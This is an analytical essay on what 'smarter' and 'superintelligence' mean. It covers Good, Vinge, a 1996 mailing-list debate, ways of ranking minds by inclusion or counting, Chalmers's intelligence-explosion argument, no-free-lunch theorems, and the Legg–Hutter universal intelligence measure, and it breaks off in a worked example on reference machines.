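# Defining Intelligence Without a Superintelligence: What "Smarter" Means, Cognitive Primitives, and How to Judge a Mind Above One's Own

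## The dispute over defining intelligence and the terms it needs

Intelligence is, roughly, whatever lets a person, an animal or a machine solve problems. Researchers have never agreed on a much more exact definition, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *My Naturalistic Awakening* mentions a collection of 71 that the AI researcher Shane Legg put together. Superintelligence is a newer word for a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every intellectual domain. The term depends on a plainer one, "smarter", so it matters whether "smarter" means anything before one has described a mind smarter than any human. If it does, one can say in advance what would make a machine superintelligent, and then check whether a given machine qualifies. If "smarter" gets its meaning only from a description of the superior mind, nothing could count for or against the claim that such a mind is possible,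 or close, or already here.

### Good's machine and Vinge's wall

In his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Most later writers start from this definition, and Yudkowsky quotes the passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities Good's definition covers, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could. That machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

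Under Good's definition, the machine has to far surpass the best human at every intellectual activity, so every part of the definition is a comparison with people. Good took for granted that we know which activities are intellectual, what it means to surpass someone at each of them, and how much counts as "far". What it means to surpass someone is easy to define in chess, since one player wins, but not in philosophy.

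Good's argument also needs a comparison that his definition doesn't provide. The definition sets a threshold just above the cleverest human, but the argument needs a second machine to be better than the first when both are already above that threshold, so comparing them with humans can't rank them. The definition also requires more than the argument needs, since a machine that beat everyone at designing machines would be enough even if it wrote poetry badly. David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, later stated the missing assumption as a "proportionality thesis": within a certain class of systems, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Using δ assumes that intelligence comes in amounts and that those amounts still make sense above the human range.

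Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, drew a different conclusion from the same starting point. His paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored, predicted "greater than human intelligence" within thirty years. It gave four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge called the event the Singularity because he saw it as the point where "our models must be discarded". His evidence was mostly the experience of fellow writers, who had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to work out carefully what technology would do. Developments they could once place millions of years away now seemed near.

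Vinge did not define greater-than-human intelligence, but he distinguished two kinds. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind running very fast, and "strong superhumanity" is something more than that, which he found hard to describe. He used an analogy instead. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would produce any human insight, and he suggested that a strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in a similar way. Most people will share this intuition, but it relies on our already ranking humans above dogs and extends that ranking past humans. Vinge did not say what the ranking is based on.

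In the same paper, however, he wrote that the best guesses about the world beyond the wall would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, and he went on to make some. Anders Sandberg reached a similar conclusion in a 2010 survey of models of technological speed-up, which Yudkowsky also quotes. He wrote that modelling an intelligence explosion seems to require an understanding of what superhuman minds are like in general, or at least some way to bound their capacities. The second option is more modest, because one can bound a mind's capacities without being able to picture the mind.

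### The exchange of 1996

The sharpest early statement of the question appeared on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who expected technology to lift most human limits. In September 1996, Eugene Leitl was arguing there that minds that increased both their number and their intelligence would set off a feedback loop lasting weeks or months. Robin Hanson, then at Caltech and later known as an economist, wanted to know what was supposed to be growing. In *What is Intelligence?*, posted on 27 September, Hanson (1996) asked, "Where do you folks think intelligence, the ability to solve mental problems, resides?" He suspected that intelligence might be mostly knowledge and speed.

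Dan Clemmensen replied the next day that intelligence has many components, including speed and knowledge. He proposed discussing only "technical creative intelligence", because that kind could feed back into building better minds. On 29 September Hanson corrected a misreading of his first post, which had said that a brain with better concepts is just a brain "of the same intelligence" that knows more. Readers took this for his own opinion, but he was paraphrasing a view he disagreed with. By 3 October Hanson was asking why a technology that augments intelligence should affect economic growth any differently from one that augments transport or lifespan. He and Clemmensen were still arguing on 9 October.

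Hanson had pointed out that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. On 16 November Yudkowsky, who would later work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered with a calculation. If computers double in speed every two years of their designers' work, and the designers themselves run on those computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months. The series adds up to four years, at which point speed is infinite. This assumes that nothing in the process, such as building a chip factory, has to wait for the outside world. Yudkowsky added, correctly, that the argument did not need "enhanced smartness" at all, so it does not answer Hanson's September question.

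Two days later Yudkowsky announced a web page, "Staring into the Singularity", which was to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". At the end of the month he asked the list to help him write a form letter that would spread the idea. Damien R. Sullivan, who posted as Twirlip of Greymist, replied with doubts. Among other things, he asked whether the Singularity would be incomprehensible even to a human who grew up in it. Yudkowsky answered on 1 December that nobody, including Vinge, can write about beings smarter than themselves. He cited Vinge's account of a rejection letter from the editor John Campbell, who had turned down a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

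The most important thread began on 2 December, when Eric Watt Forste passed on Sandberg's complaint about "singularity-worship" on the list and added that no two people agreed on what the Singularity was. Yudkowsky sent a long and somewhat heated reply the same day, saying he knew from experience "the sheer blank impossibility of imagining someone smarter than you are". On 3 December, Sullivan asked how Yudkowsky could be sure that the curve would keep rising rather than level off at some universal point. Yudkowsky replied with the definition of smartness from his web page, which is based on what a mind finds obvious, what it can comprehend and what it can invent.

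Forste objected on the 4th that this "measure of smartness" came with no way of measuring anything. He repeated the objection in a private letter, and Yudkowsky replied on the list on the 5th with a second definition, which says when one system is smarter than another. (On the 11th he named Forste, with permission, as the letter's author.) John K. Clark, who had been disputing another of Yudkowsky's web pages, joined in on the 6th. Yudkowsky had offered the mental rotation of pictures as a precise, testable kind of smartness. Clark called it "a very dull part" of intelligence and said an old Apple II does it better than a person. On the 9th Sullivan still maintained that people could at least simulate the higher minds, and so follow them. By the 14th Yudkowsky and another correspondent were discussing whether understanding a thing is the same as being able to predict it.

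These are quick emails, not papers, and some of their claims rest on one person's test scores. On 2 December Yudkowsky insisted that nobody can imagine a smarter mind. By 5 December, after Sullivan and Forste pressed him, he had written two definitions of smartness, neither of which mentions a superhuman mind. Both definitions may be bad, but being unable to imagine a smarter mind did not stop him from attempting them, and none of the objections he received depended on that inability.

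### Agents, problems, universal machines and checking

The correspondents used a handful of ideas without stopping to explain them.

An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a person, an animal or a program. This definition doesn't specify where the agent ends, and where we draw that boundary can decide a comparison. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. If the person and workstation count as one agent, superhuman test scores are decades old, but if only the person counts, those scores depend on outside help.

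A problem is a starting situation together with a standard for which outcomes count as a solution, and usually some limits on time and tools. Changing the standard changes the problem, even if the situation is the same, so "win this chess game" and "win it in under thirty moves" are different problems. A problem need not have a solution. Sullivan joked about somebody who turns the whole Earth into a brain to win deal 11,982 of the card game FreeCell. Exhaustive computer searches have since shown that nobody can win that deal, so the planet-sized brain would have no better chance of winning than a person, though it might prove that the deal is unwinnable.

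Sullivan's side of the argument uses the idea of a Turing-universal system, one that can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules, and he showed that one such machine can imitate any other if the other machine's table is written on its tape. An ordinary laptop is universal except that its memory is finite. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which both men had read, Douglas Hofstadter describes a toy programming language that is not universal, called BlooP, in which every loop must fix its maximum number of repetitions before it starts. BlooP programs can add, multiply and test for primes, but there are well-defined calculations that none of them can do. Without that limit on loops, the language becomes FlooP, which is universal. Sullivan suspected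 that humans had already made the step from limited computation, like BlooP's, to universal computation.

The proviso about time and memory is very important here, because a universal machine may need longer than the age of the universe to imitate a better one. Universality also has limits. *Singularity Worship* (Clark, 20 December 1996) describes a program, which takes five minutes to write, that looks for the smallest even number above 4 that is not the sum of two odd primes and stops when it finds one. Nobody in 1996 could say whether it would ever stop. Turing proved that no single procedure can settle this question for every program, but his proof leaves open whether somebody will settle it for Clark's.

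Lastly, finding an answer is a different task from checking one. Suppose someone has to find two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051. Trying the primes in order fails twenty-two times before 83 works, but checking the answer "83 times 97" takes one multiplication. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still do the multiplication easily, but searching by trial is infeasible. Computer scientists study this gap with two classes of problem. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, but whether every problem in NP is also in P is an open question.

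Yudkowsky described the difference between what a mind can invent and what it can comprehend as "somewhat like" the difference between P and NP. He was right to hedge, because the classes describe how the work grows over an endless family of problems, not how two minds compare on a single problem. Checking is also not always easier than solving. Someone who claims that a certain chess move wins by force may have no short proof, only an enormous tree of replies.

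### Three ways to lean on a superior mind

With these terms, we can distinguish three ways a definition of intelligence can draw on an imagined superior mind. This is a working division, and none of the writers above proposed it.

A definition may name a superior mind as its ideal and grade everyone by how near they come to it. This often works because the ideal can be specified without imagining what that mind would think. Perfect chess, for example, can be defined precisely: a perfect player never turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. It also matters whether anyone can work out how far a real player falls short of the ideal.

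A definition may also set its scale by extrapolation. Late in December a subscriber with a self-reported IQ of 160 wondered how much patience an AI with an IQ of 1600 would need to put up with humanity. Yudkowsky replied with a clergyman's survey of heaven, whose walls stand 396,000 times higher than the Great Wall of China. The mockery was fair, because modern IQ scores report a person's place in a population, with an average of 100 and, on most tests, a standard deviation of 15. A score of 160 is four standard deviations above average, or about one person in 30,000 on a bell curve. A score of 1600 would be a hundred standard deviations above average, rarer than one in 10^2000. Only about 10^11 people have ever lived, so no population gives that score a meaning. Vinge's "1000 times your capabilities in every way" has the same problem, as does the δ in the proportionality thesis until someone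 specifies its units.

Last, a definition can require a superior mind as judge. If "smarter" meant "ranked higher by a mind wiser than both", no human could apply the word at the top of the range, however clear it was lower down. Yudkowsky came close to this on 2 December, when he wrote that the work of someone smarter than you is almost impossible to comprehend. Good's definition has the same problem wherever no human can tell whether the cleverest human has been surpassed at some activity. How serious the problem is depends on the activity and on how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one. The science fiction writer Larry Niven, in a passage that Yudkowsky had quoted the day before, thought it difficult but not impossible to write a character brighter than the author, because the character can solve in moments a puzzle that took the writer months. The writer is slower than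 the character but still knows that the solution is right.

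## Saying that one mind is smarter than another

Under Yudkowsky's definition of 5 December 1996, one system is smarter than another if it can solve more problems "or solve them more elegantly". Applying the definition requires two systems and some problems to compare them on, but no numerical measure of either system's intelligence, just as a balance can show which of two stones is heavier without showing how much either weighs.

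The "or" allows two systems to each be smarter than the other. If X solves ten problems clumsily and Y solves nine of them neatly, X is smarter because it solves more, and Y is smarter because it solves them better. The simplest repair is to let elegance decide only between systems that solve exactly the same problems. But Yudkowsky added that elegance "is in the mind", so two observers with different tastes could still break the same tie in opposite ways.

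### Two readings of "more problems"

"X is smarter than Y" can mean that X solves every problem Y solves and at least one that Y doesn't. This ranking by inclusion is only a partial order, because some pairs may stay unranked when each system solves a problem the other doesn't. The statement can also mean that X solves more problems than Y on a fixed, finite list, which ranks every pair except ties.

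Suppose A solves problems 1, 2, 3 and 4, B solves 1 and 2, and C solves 3, 5 and 6. A ranks above B by both inclusion and counting, because it solves everything B does and more. Inclusion doesn't rank A against C, because each solves problems the other can't, but counting puts A ahead by 4 to 3. If we add problems 7 and 8, which only C can solve, counting puts C ahead by 5 to 4, although neither A nor C has changed.

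Inclusion ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when every possible count does. If X solves everything that Y solves, X scores at least as high as Y on any list of problems. If Y solves even one problem that X can't, Y scores higher on a list containing only that problem. When inclusion doesn't rank two minds, any ranking that a count gives them comes from the choice of problems and the weight each one gets.

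Counting also fails when the list is infinite. If one calculator can multiply any two whole numbers and another can multiply only even ones, both solve infinitely many problems, so counting can't rank one above the other. The first still ranks higher by inclusion, because it solves every problem the second solves and others that the second can't.

Inclusion and counting also differ when people work in teams. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) gives one property that we might expect intelligence to have, that more intelligent members make a more intelligent team. Suppose a team solves every problem that any of its members can solve. Under inclusion, a smarter member solves everything the old member did and more, so replacing each member with a smarter one never loses the team a problem. Under counting, it can. For example, if one person solves problems 1 and 2 and another solves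 4 and 5, their team solves four problems. Replacing both with people who solve problems 1, 2 and 3 raises each member's score from two to three, but the new team solves only three problems.

### When results come in grades

Many tasks aren't simply solved or unsolved, and elegance is also a matter of degree. Alexander's paper deals with this more general case, in which agents act in an environment, such as a video game, and collect numerical rewards, such as points. Alexander compares the intelligence of two agents without giving either one an intelligence score. Instead, he treats the environments as voters, each voting for the agent that earned more reward in it.

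The obvious rule, a majority vote across tasks, can produce a cycle. Suppose three agents finish in the order A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on another, and C, A, B on a third. A beats B on two tasks out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Alexander notes that many practical methods of comparing agents are non-transitive, meaning that they allow such cycles. Yudkowsky's elegance clause would allow them too if "more elegantly" meant "more elegantly on most problems", since the three agents could solve the same three problems and differ only in how elegantly they did so.

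The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one consistent ranking and that meet two conditions. If every voter prefers one candidate to another, the combined ranking must too, and how it orders any two candidates must depend only on how the voters rank those two. With finitely many voters, the only such rules make one voter a dictator. Adding up scores avoids the theorem, but only by assuming that a point on one task counts as much as a point on another.

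In this setting, a dictator would be a single environment that settles every comparison. Alexander shows that no environment that responds in a fixed way can do this. For any agent, one can record its actions in that environment and build a second agent that repeats them while ignoring everything it observes. Both earn the same reward, so the environment can't distinguish a capable agent from one that only replays its actions.

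With infinitely many environments, rules without a dictator do exist. Alexander builds them from a free ultrafilter, which specifies which sets of environments are decisive, meaning that an agent ahead in all of them counts as smarter. For any set, either it or its complement is decisive, the overlap of two decisive sets is also decisive, and no single environment is decisive alone. The resulting comparison is transitive but useless in practice, because every proof that free ultrafilters exist is non-constructive, so nobody can exhibit one. No finite set of environments is ever decisive, so reversing the results of a million tests would not change the verdict. And if each of two agents is ahead in infinitely many environments, some free ultrafilters favour one agent and some the other, so somebody still has to choose which ultrafilter to use.

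### Forste's objection and the faster computer

Forste had complained that Yudkowsky offered a measure of smartness with no way of measuring it. He was also doubtful because "intelligence" seemed to him to name a cluster of distinct skills that nobody had yet disentangled, though he thought any one of them might be measurable someday. He gave the example that even a desktop workstation had no general benchmark of value. When someone asked him to optimise software, he always had to ask which axis they wanted it optimised on. In the letter that Yudkowsky answered on the 5th, Forste went further and denied that there was any generalised skill of problem solving. He saw no reason to think that all skills reduce to some "uberskill", and he held that nobody can measure an ill-defined bundle.

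Yudkowsky accepted that there are several kinds of smartness. On the 4th he wrote that one person may be good at rotating mental images but bad at motor skills, while another traces single causal links well but can't build long causal chains. He proposed the SAT, the American college entrance test, as a measure of tracing single links, and Rubik's Cube as a probable measure of visual skill. His evidence about the SAT was that he had scored extremely high on it at eleven, had an IQ of 143, and did causal analysis. But one person's case can't show which of his many traits the test measures. By the 5th he claimed only that rotating mental images was precise and testable, and he admitted that the other types were vaguer, so Forste's complaint about measurement mostly stands.

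Yudkowsky had a better answer to the remark about workstations: "Nonetheless, my PowerCenter 120 beats my old Plus." The PowerCenter was a Macintosh clone from 1996, and the Macintosh Plus dated from 1986. He was right because of inclusion. The newer machine could do practically everything the older one could, and do it faster, so any sensible benchmark would have given the same result and nobody needed to agree on one. Forste was also right, but his question about axes comes up with a different pair of machines, such as two workstations of the same year and price, one with faster graphics and the other with faster disks.

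Forste also gave a reason to expect pairs like his to be common. He wrote that improving a complex system in one area nearly always worsens its performance in another. Yudkowsky replied that he knew this, and cited his own "Algernon's Law", which holds that any major enhancement of human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. But that law is about survival and reproduction. An animal could improve at every mental skill and still be at a disadvantage because it needs more food, so the law doesn't settle whether mental skills trade off against one another.

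How often inclusion ranks two minds depends heavily on how many skills they differ in. Suppose two agents differ in n skills, and each is equally likely to be ahead in any one of them, independently of the rest. The chance that one or the other is ahead in all n is 2 divided by 2^n, which is a half for two skills, 1 in 512 for ten, and about 1 in 524,000 for twenty. Positive correlations between skills raise this chance, and trade-offs lower it.

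### An intelligence explosion without "intelligence"

If intelligence is a bundle of abilities, there seems to be no single quantity that increases in Good's argument that machines would design ever better machines. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tries to rescue the argument. His first version still refers to intelligence. Human-level AI leads to AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI+ leads to AI++, a system at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He grants that this makes no sense unless intelligence exists and we can compare it between systems. He then replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have G. H is a capacity that we care about and that rises with G. His examples are programming ability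 for G and some specific reasoning ability for H.

Let G(a) be the amount of the capacity that system a has, and let G′(a) be the largest amount that any system created by a could have. G is self-amplifying for us if we can create something with more G than we have and if, among its successors, G′ rises at least in proportion to G. Suppose the best system we can build has δ times our own G, with δ greater than 1. By proportionality, the best system it can build has at least δ times its G, or δ² times ours. After n generations, G is at least δ^n times ours. It reaches a hundred times ours within 49 generations if δ is 1.1, and within seven if δ is 2.

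For H, Chalmers requires only that, for any given level of H, there is some level of G above which every system in the relevant class exceeds that level of H. He concludes that G and H will both grow without limit unless a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop prevents it. The argument doesn't require general intelligence, or any correlation other than the one between G and H. That correlation can be indirect. For example, Chalmers says that better designers may not be happier, but they may be better at creating happy systems.

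This is an improvement, since a critic who says there is no such thing as intelligence can no longer object. But programming ability is a bundle too. One programmer may be good at finding faults in old code and another at designing new systems, and they compare with each other as A does with C. Chalmers represents G by a positive real number, which assumes that any two programmers can be ranked, because any two real numbers can be.

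He has also assumed that the ratios between those numbers mean something. Chalmers himself points out that if the intelligence version of the argument succeeds on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure. If successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8, replacing each score x with x/(1+x) gives 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. The order is the same, but the scores never reach 1.

The trick also works in reverse, against the version without intelligence. Suppose that each machine designs one successor, and that the gains in some natural unit are 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, halving every time. The gains together come to about 21 per cent, too little to count as an explosion. Yet someone could relabel the same machines 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the relabelled G would satisfy Chalmers's proportionality condition. Chalmers says that one might also require degrees of G to correspond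 to degrees of the capacity, and this example shows that a rise in G means little without that requirement. The argument would then depend entirely on H, and on whether the abilities we care about keep improving in units chosen for independent reasons.

As evidence for proportionality, Chalmers observes that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can separate inventing the computer from inventing nothing important. This shows that small differences in ability can produce large differences in what people design. It doesn't show that a better designer produces a still better designer, because the computers Turing designed did not design better computers.

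In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers reports a parody from a teacher in a Berkeley audience. A superteacher is a teacher whom we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The argument has the same form as Good's, but few people will believe its conclusion. Chalmers answers that we may not know how to teach a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better need not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, since the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns. AI design may well differ from teaching in this respect, but only facts about design can show whether it does, since the form of the argument is the same in both cases. Chalmers agrees that his case may depend largely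 on proportionality, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it.

### What "superintelligence" adds to "smarter"

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and the fields it names range from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. To understand this definition, one has to know what "smarter" means, at least within a single field, and then specify the fields, the margin that counts as "much", and how many exceptions "practically" allows.

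The definition also leaves unclear whom the machine has to beat. If it must beat the best physicist at physics and the best negotiator at negotiating, its opponent is a composite that no actual person matches. Good's phrase "any man however clever" is unclear in the same way.

Bostrom denies that a company or the scientific community is a superintelligence. Each can do things that no individual can, but neither is an intellect, and each does much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Inclusion therefore doesn't rank the scientific community above or below a single scientist, just as it doesn't rank A and C.

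Bostrom later changed the wording to "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, the physician Sotos (2021) quotes this version and contrasts a superintelligence with a "savant", a program that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains. Pocket calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold are both savants. Sotos imagines a superintelligence that surpasses a human in 17 of 20 domains. Inclusion would rank neither above the other, since the human may still be better in the other three. So "virtually all" is closer to counting domains and requiring a high number, and the result depends on which domains are listed, as with any count.

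Inclusion can also hold when the smarter mind is not superintelligent. Sotos describes a person working with a savant. Together they do at least as well as a person alone in every domain and better in a few. By inclusion, someone with a calculator is smarter than the same person without it, provided that the person and calculator count as one agent. Inclusion tells us which mind is smarter but not by how much, so Bostrom also needs "much" and "greatly".

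### Favouring no species

All of these definitions of superintelligence use humans as the benchmark. In *Intelligent Behaviour*, the philosopher Coelho Mollo argues that a definition of intelligence itself must be species-neutral, favouring no species in advance. This rules out language, chess and predicate logic as criteria, which people have tended to choose because they seem uniquely human. He objects that such criteria tie intelligence, without justification, to one animal's abilities and needs, and leave researchers who study animals and those who study machines without a shared concept. He also asks that a definition not favour living things over artefacts.

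His own proposal defines intelligence by behaviour alone. A system is intelligent if, often enough, its behaviour is appropriate across a variety of circumstances, responds to new ones, suits goals that the system plausibly has, and changes appropriately with past experience. A program that only recognises objects in pictures does not meet this definition, because it handles one kind of task.

The standard objection to behavioural accounts of intelligence is Ned Block's imaginary machine, which responds sensibly to every possible input just by looking up the response in a giant table. It resembles Alexander's recording, extended to every situation. Coelho Mollo replies that the laws of nature rule out such a machine, and that he is describing the symptoms of intelligence, not its essence. Those symptoms are enough to identify intelligent systems in practice, but they help less with ranking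 them, because one system's behaviour may be more general while another's is more flexible.

Using humans as a threshold doesn't by itself break the rule. A town can forbid buildings taller than its cathedral and still measure every building's height in the same way. The list of fields is more likely to favour humans. Daniel Dennett objected to Chalmers that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. His answer defends the importance of his conclusion, but it doesn't show that the measure is fair to other minds.

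Yudkowsky's definition names no species, so it passes the test as written, but the choice of problems can still favor one. Even Vinge's ranking of humans above dogs depends on the list. A trained dog can follow a person's scent across a field hours later, which no human can do. If that is one of the problems, inclusion ranks neither the human nor the dog above the other. Anyone who strikes tracking from the list because it depends on a good nose also has to say how much of a human's success at reading small print depends on good eyes.

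## Choosing which problems count, and how much

To rank the human against the dog, somebody has to decide how much following a scent counts compared with reading small print. Even if every task on the list gets the same weight, the result still depends on how finely the list divides them. The human wins 3 to 1 if reading small print, road signs and handwriting are separate entries and following a scent is only one, but the dog wins 3 to 1 if tracking people, deer and truffles are separate entries and reading is only one.

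Weights also matter within a single problem when results arrive over time. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points a turn. Another agent explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2 points a turn, and then earns a full point every turn. After 100 turns the quick agent has about 90 points and the explorer has 36. After 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. Which agent did better depends on how much a late point is worth compared with an early one.

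If we include every possible problem and weight them all equally, which is a natural way to avoid favouritism, nobody comes out ahead of anybody else.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready proved this for search problems in 1997. A search problem has a finite set of places to look, each holding one of a finite set of values, and the goal is to find a good value, such as the lowest. A search method picks places one at a time, never repeating one, and may use the values already found to choose the next place. A function here is one complete assignment of values to places.

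*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) restates the theorem in terms of probability. Suppose we draw a function at random, with every possible function equally likely, and a method checks its value at m points. Each possible list of m values then has the same probability whichever method we use. Any score that depends only on the values found, such as the lowest of ten values, therefore has the same average for every method.

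The proof is short. When every function is equally likely, the value at each place is like a separate roll of a fair die. The rolls already seen reveal nothing about the others, so wherever the method looks next, it gets a fresh roll. On average, a method that stays close to the best value found so far does no better than one that deliberately moves away from it. (The theorem counts looks, not computing time, so one method can still be quicker to run than another.)

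A method that beats blind random search on some functions must therefore do worse, on average, on the rest. Ranking by inclusion doesn't help either once the list contains every function. If one method did at least as well as another on every function and better on one, it would have a higher average, which the theorem rules out.

Prediction has the same difficulty. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the example of an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. We learn that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and we have to predict what it returns for 0. Most people will guess 0, assuming that the function returns its input. But the function that returns the remainder when x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) is divided by 19 also fits all three observations, and it returns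 9 for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0.

Some methods can still do better than others on the problems people actually face. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version of the theorem. All methods have the same average performance over a finite set of functions if and only if the functions are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if, for every function it contains, it also contains every version with the same values shuffled among the places. Shuffling the squares on a height map of Scotland, for example, would put summits next to seabed all over the map, and no real country looks like that. A set of real landscapes is therefore not closed under permutation, and walking uphill may well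 find a summit sooner than checking squares at random. Igel and Toussaint add that the problems that matter in practice are unlikely to form a set closed under permutation.

So one mind can be better than another in a structured world, but only because some problems come up there more often than others. The theorem doesn't identify those problems, and Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience alone can't either. Guessing the next problem from past ones is itself a prediction problem, so the same counting argument applies to it. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in a huge population computes some fixed function, and only those that give the right answer to the day's input survive. After three days, every survivor has answered three inputs correctly. But if the first generation contained every function equally often, only one survivor in nineteen gets the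 fourth input right, which is no better than chance. The population does better only if it started with more creatures that compute the right functions. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution had such a start, because molecules form simple circuits more readily than complicated ones.

### Weighting problems by simplicity

Legg and Hutter's measure builds in a preference for simplicity. They first define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In every environment, the agent's goal is to collect reward, as in Alexander's comparison. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a capable player will eventually notice and change its guess.

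Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π, where an agent is any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each next action. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in the environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. Capping the total also resolves the problem of the quick agent and the explorer, since each environment now determines how its reward is divided between early and late.

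K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a particular universal computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment that needs a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits. The weights can't all be equal, because E is infinite. With these weights, the sum is at most 1 because no valid program is the beginning of another.

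Legg and Hutter defend these weights by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on it. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, even though the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will be right more often if simple environments count for more. The weights therefore reward expecting simple patterns, but this doesn't show that they should. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

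An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not its difficulty. A very complex environment can be easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter also argue that Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would score very low, because chess is too complex to have much weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can exploit basic regularities in almost any environment. They say it is hard to know without experiments how humans would score, since much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

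### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described some years earlier. It starts by giving every computable environment μ the probability 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation it revises these probabilities, considers every possible outcome of every possible plan, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment.

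Legg and Hutter's measure isn't ideal-anchored, because it doesn't use this best possible mind to fix its scale. A score of 0.3 means a certain weighted total of reward. AIXI doesn't appear in the formula, so we can compare two agents without knowing what AIXI would do.

Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. The measure's weights are also exactly AIXI's initial beliefs. AIXI scores highest because it expects each environment in the same proportion as the measure counts it, and if the weights were different, an agent with different expectations would score highest. AIXI is therefore just the agent that maximizes the measure, but anyone who doubts that its initial beliefs are a sensible place to start has the same reason to doubt the weights.

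The agent with the highest score also isn't necessarily the best one on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with a good deal of built-in knowledge of Earth will do better here than AIXI. For example, it says nobody should want AIXI to drive a self-driving car, even though Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

### Changing the reference machine

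The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K depends on the reference machine. Suppose only three environments matter, and their shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long on one machine but 3, 2 and 1 bits long on another.

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Weight, one machine | Weight, other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
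| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

With the original weights, A scores 0.1 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.4375 and B scores 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.0125 = 0.4875, so B is more intelligent. With the weights reversed, the same two agents score 0.70 and 0.1875, so A is more intelligent.

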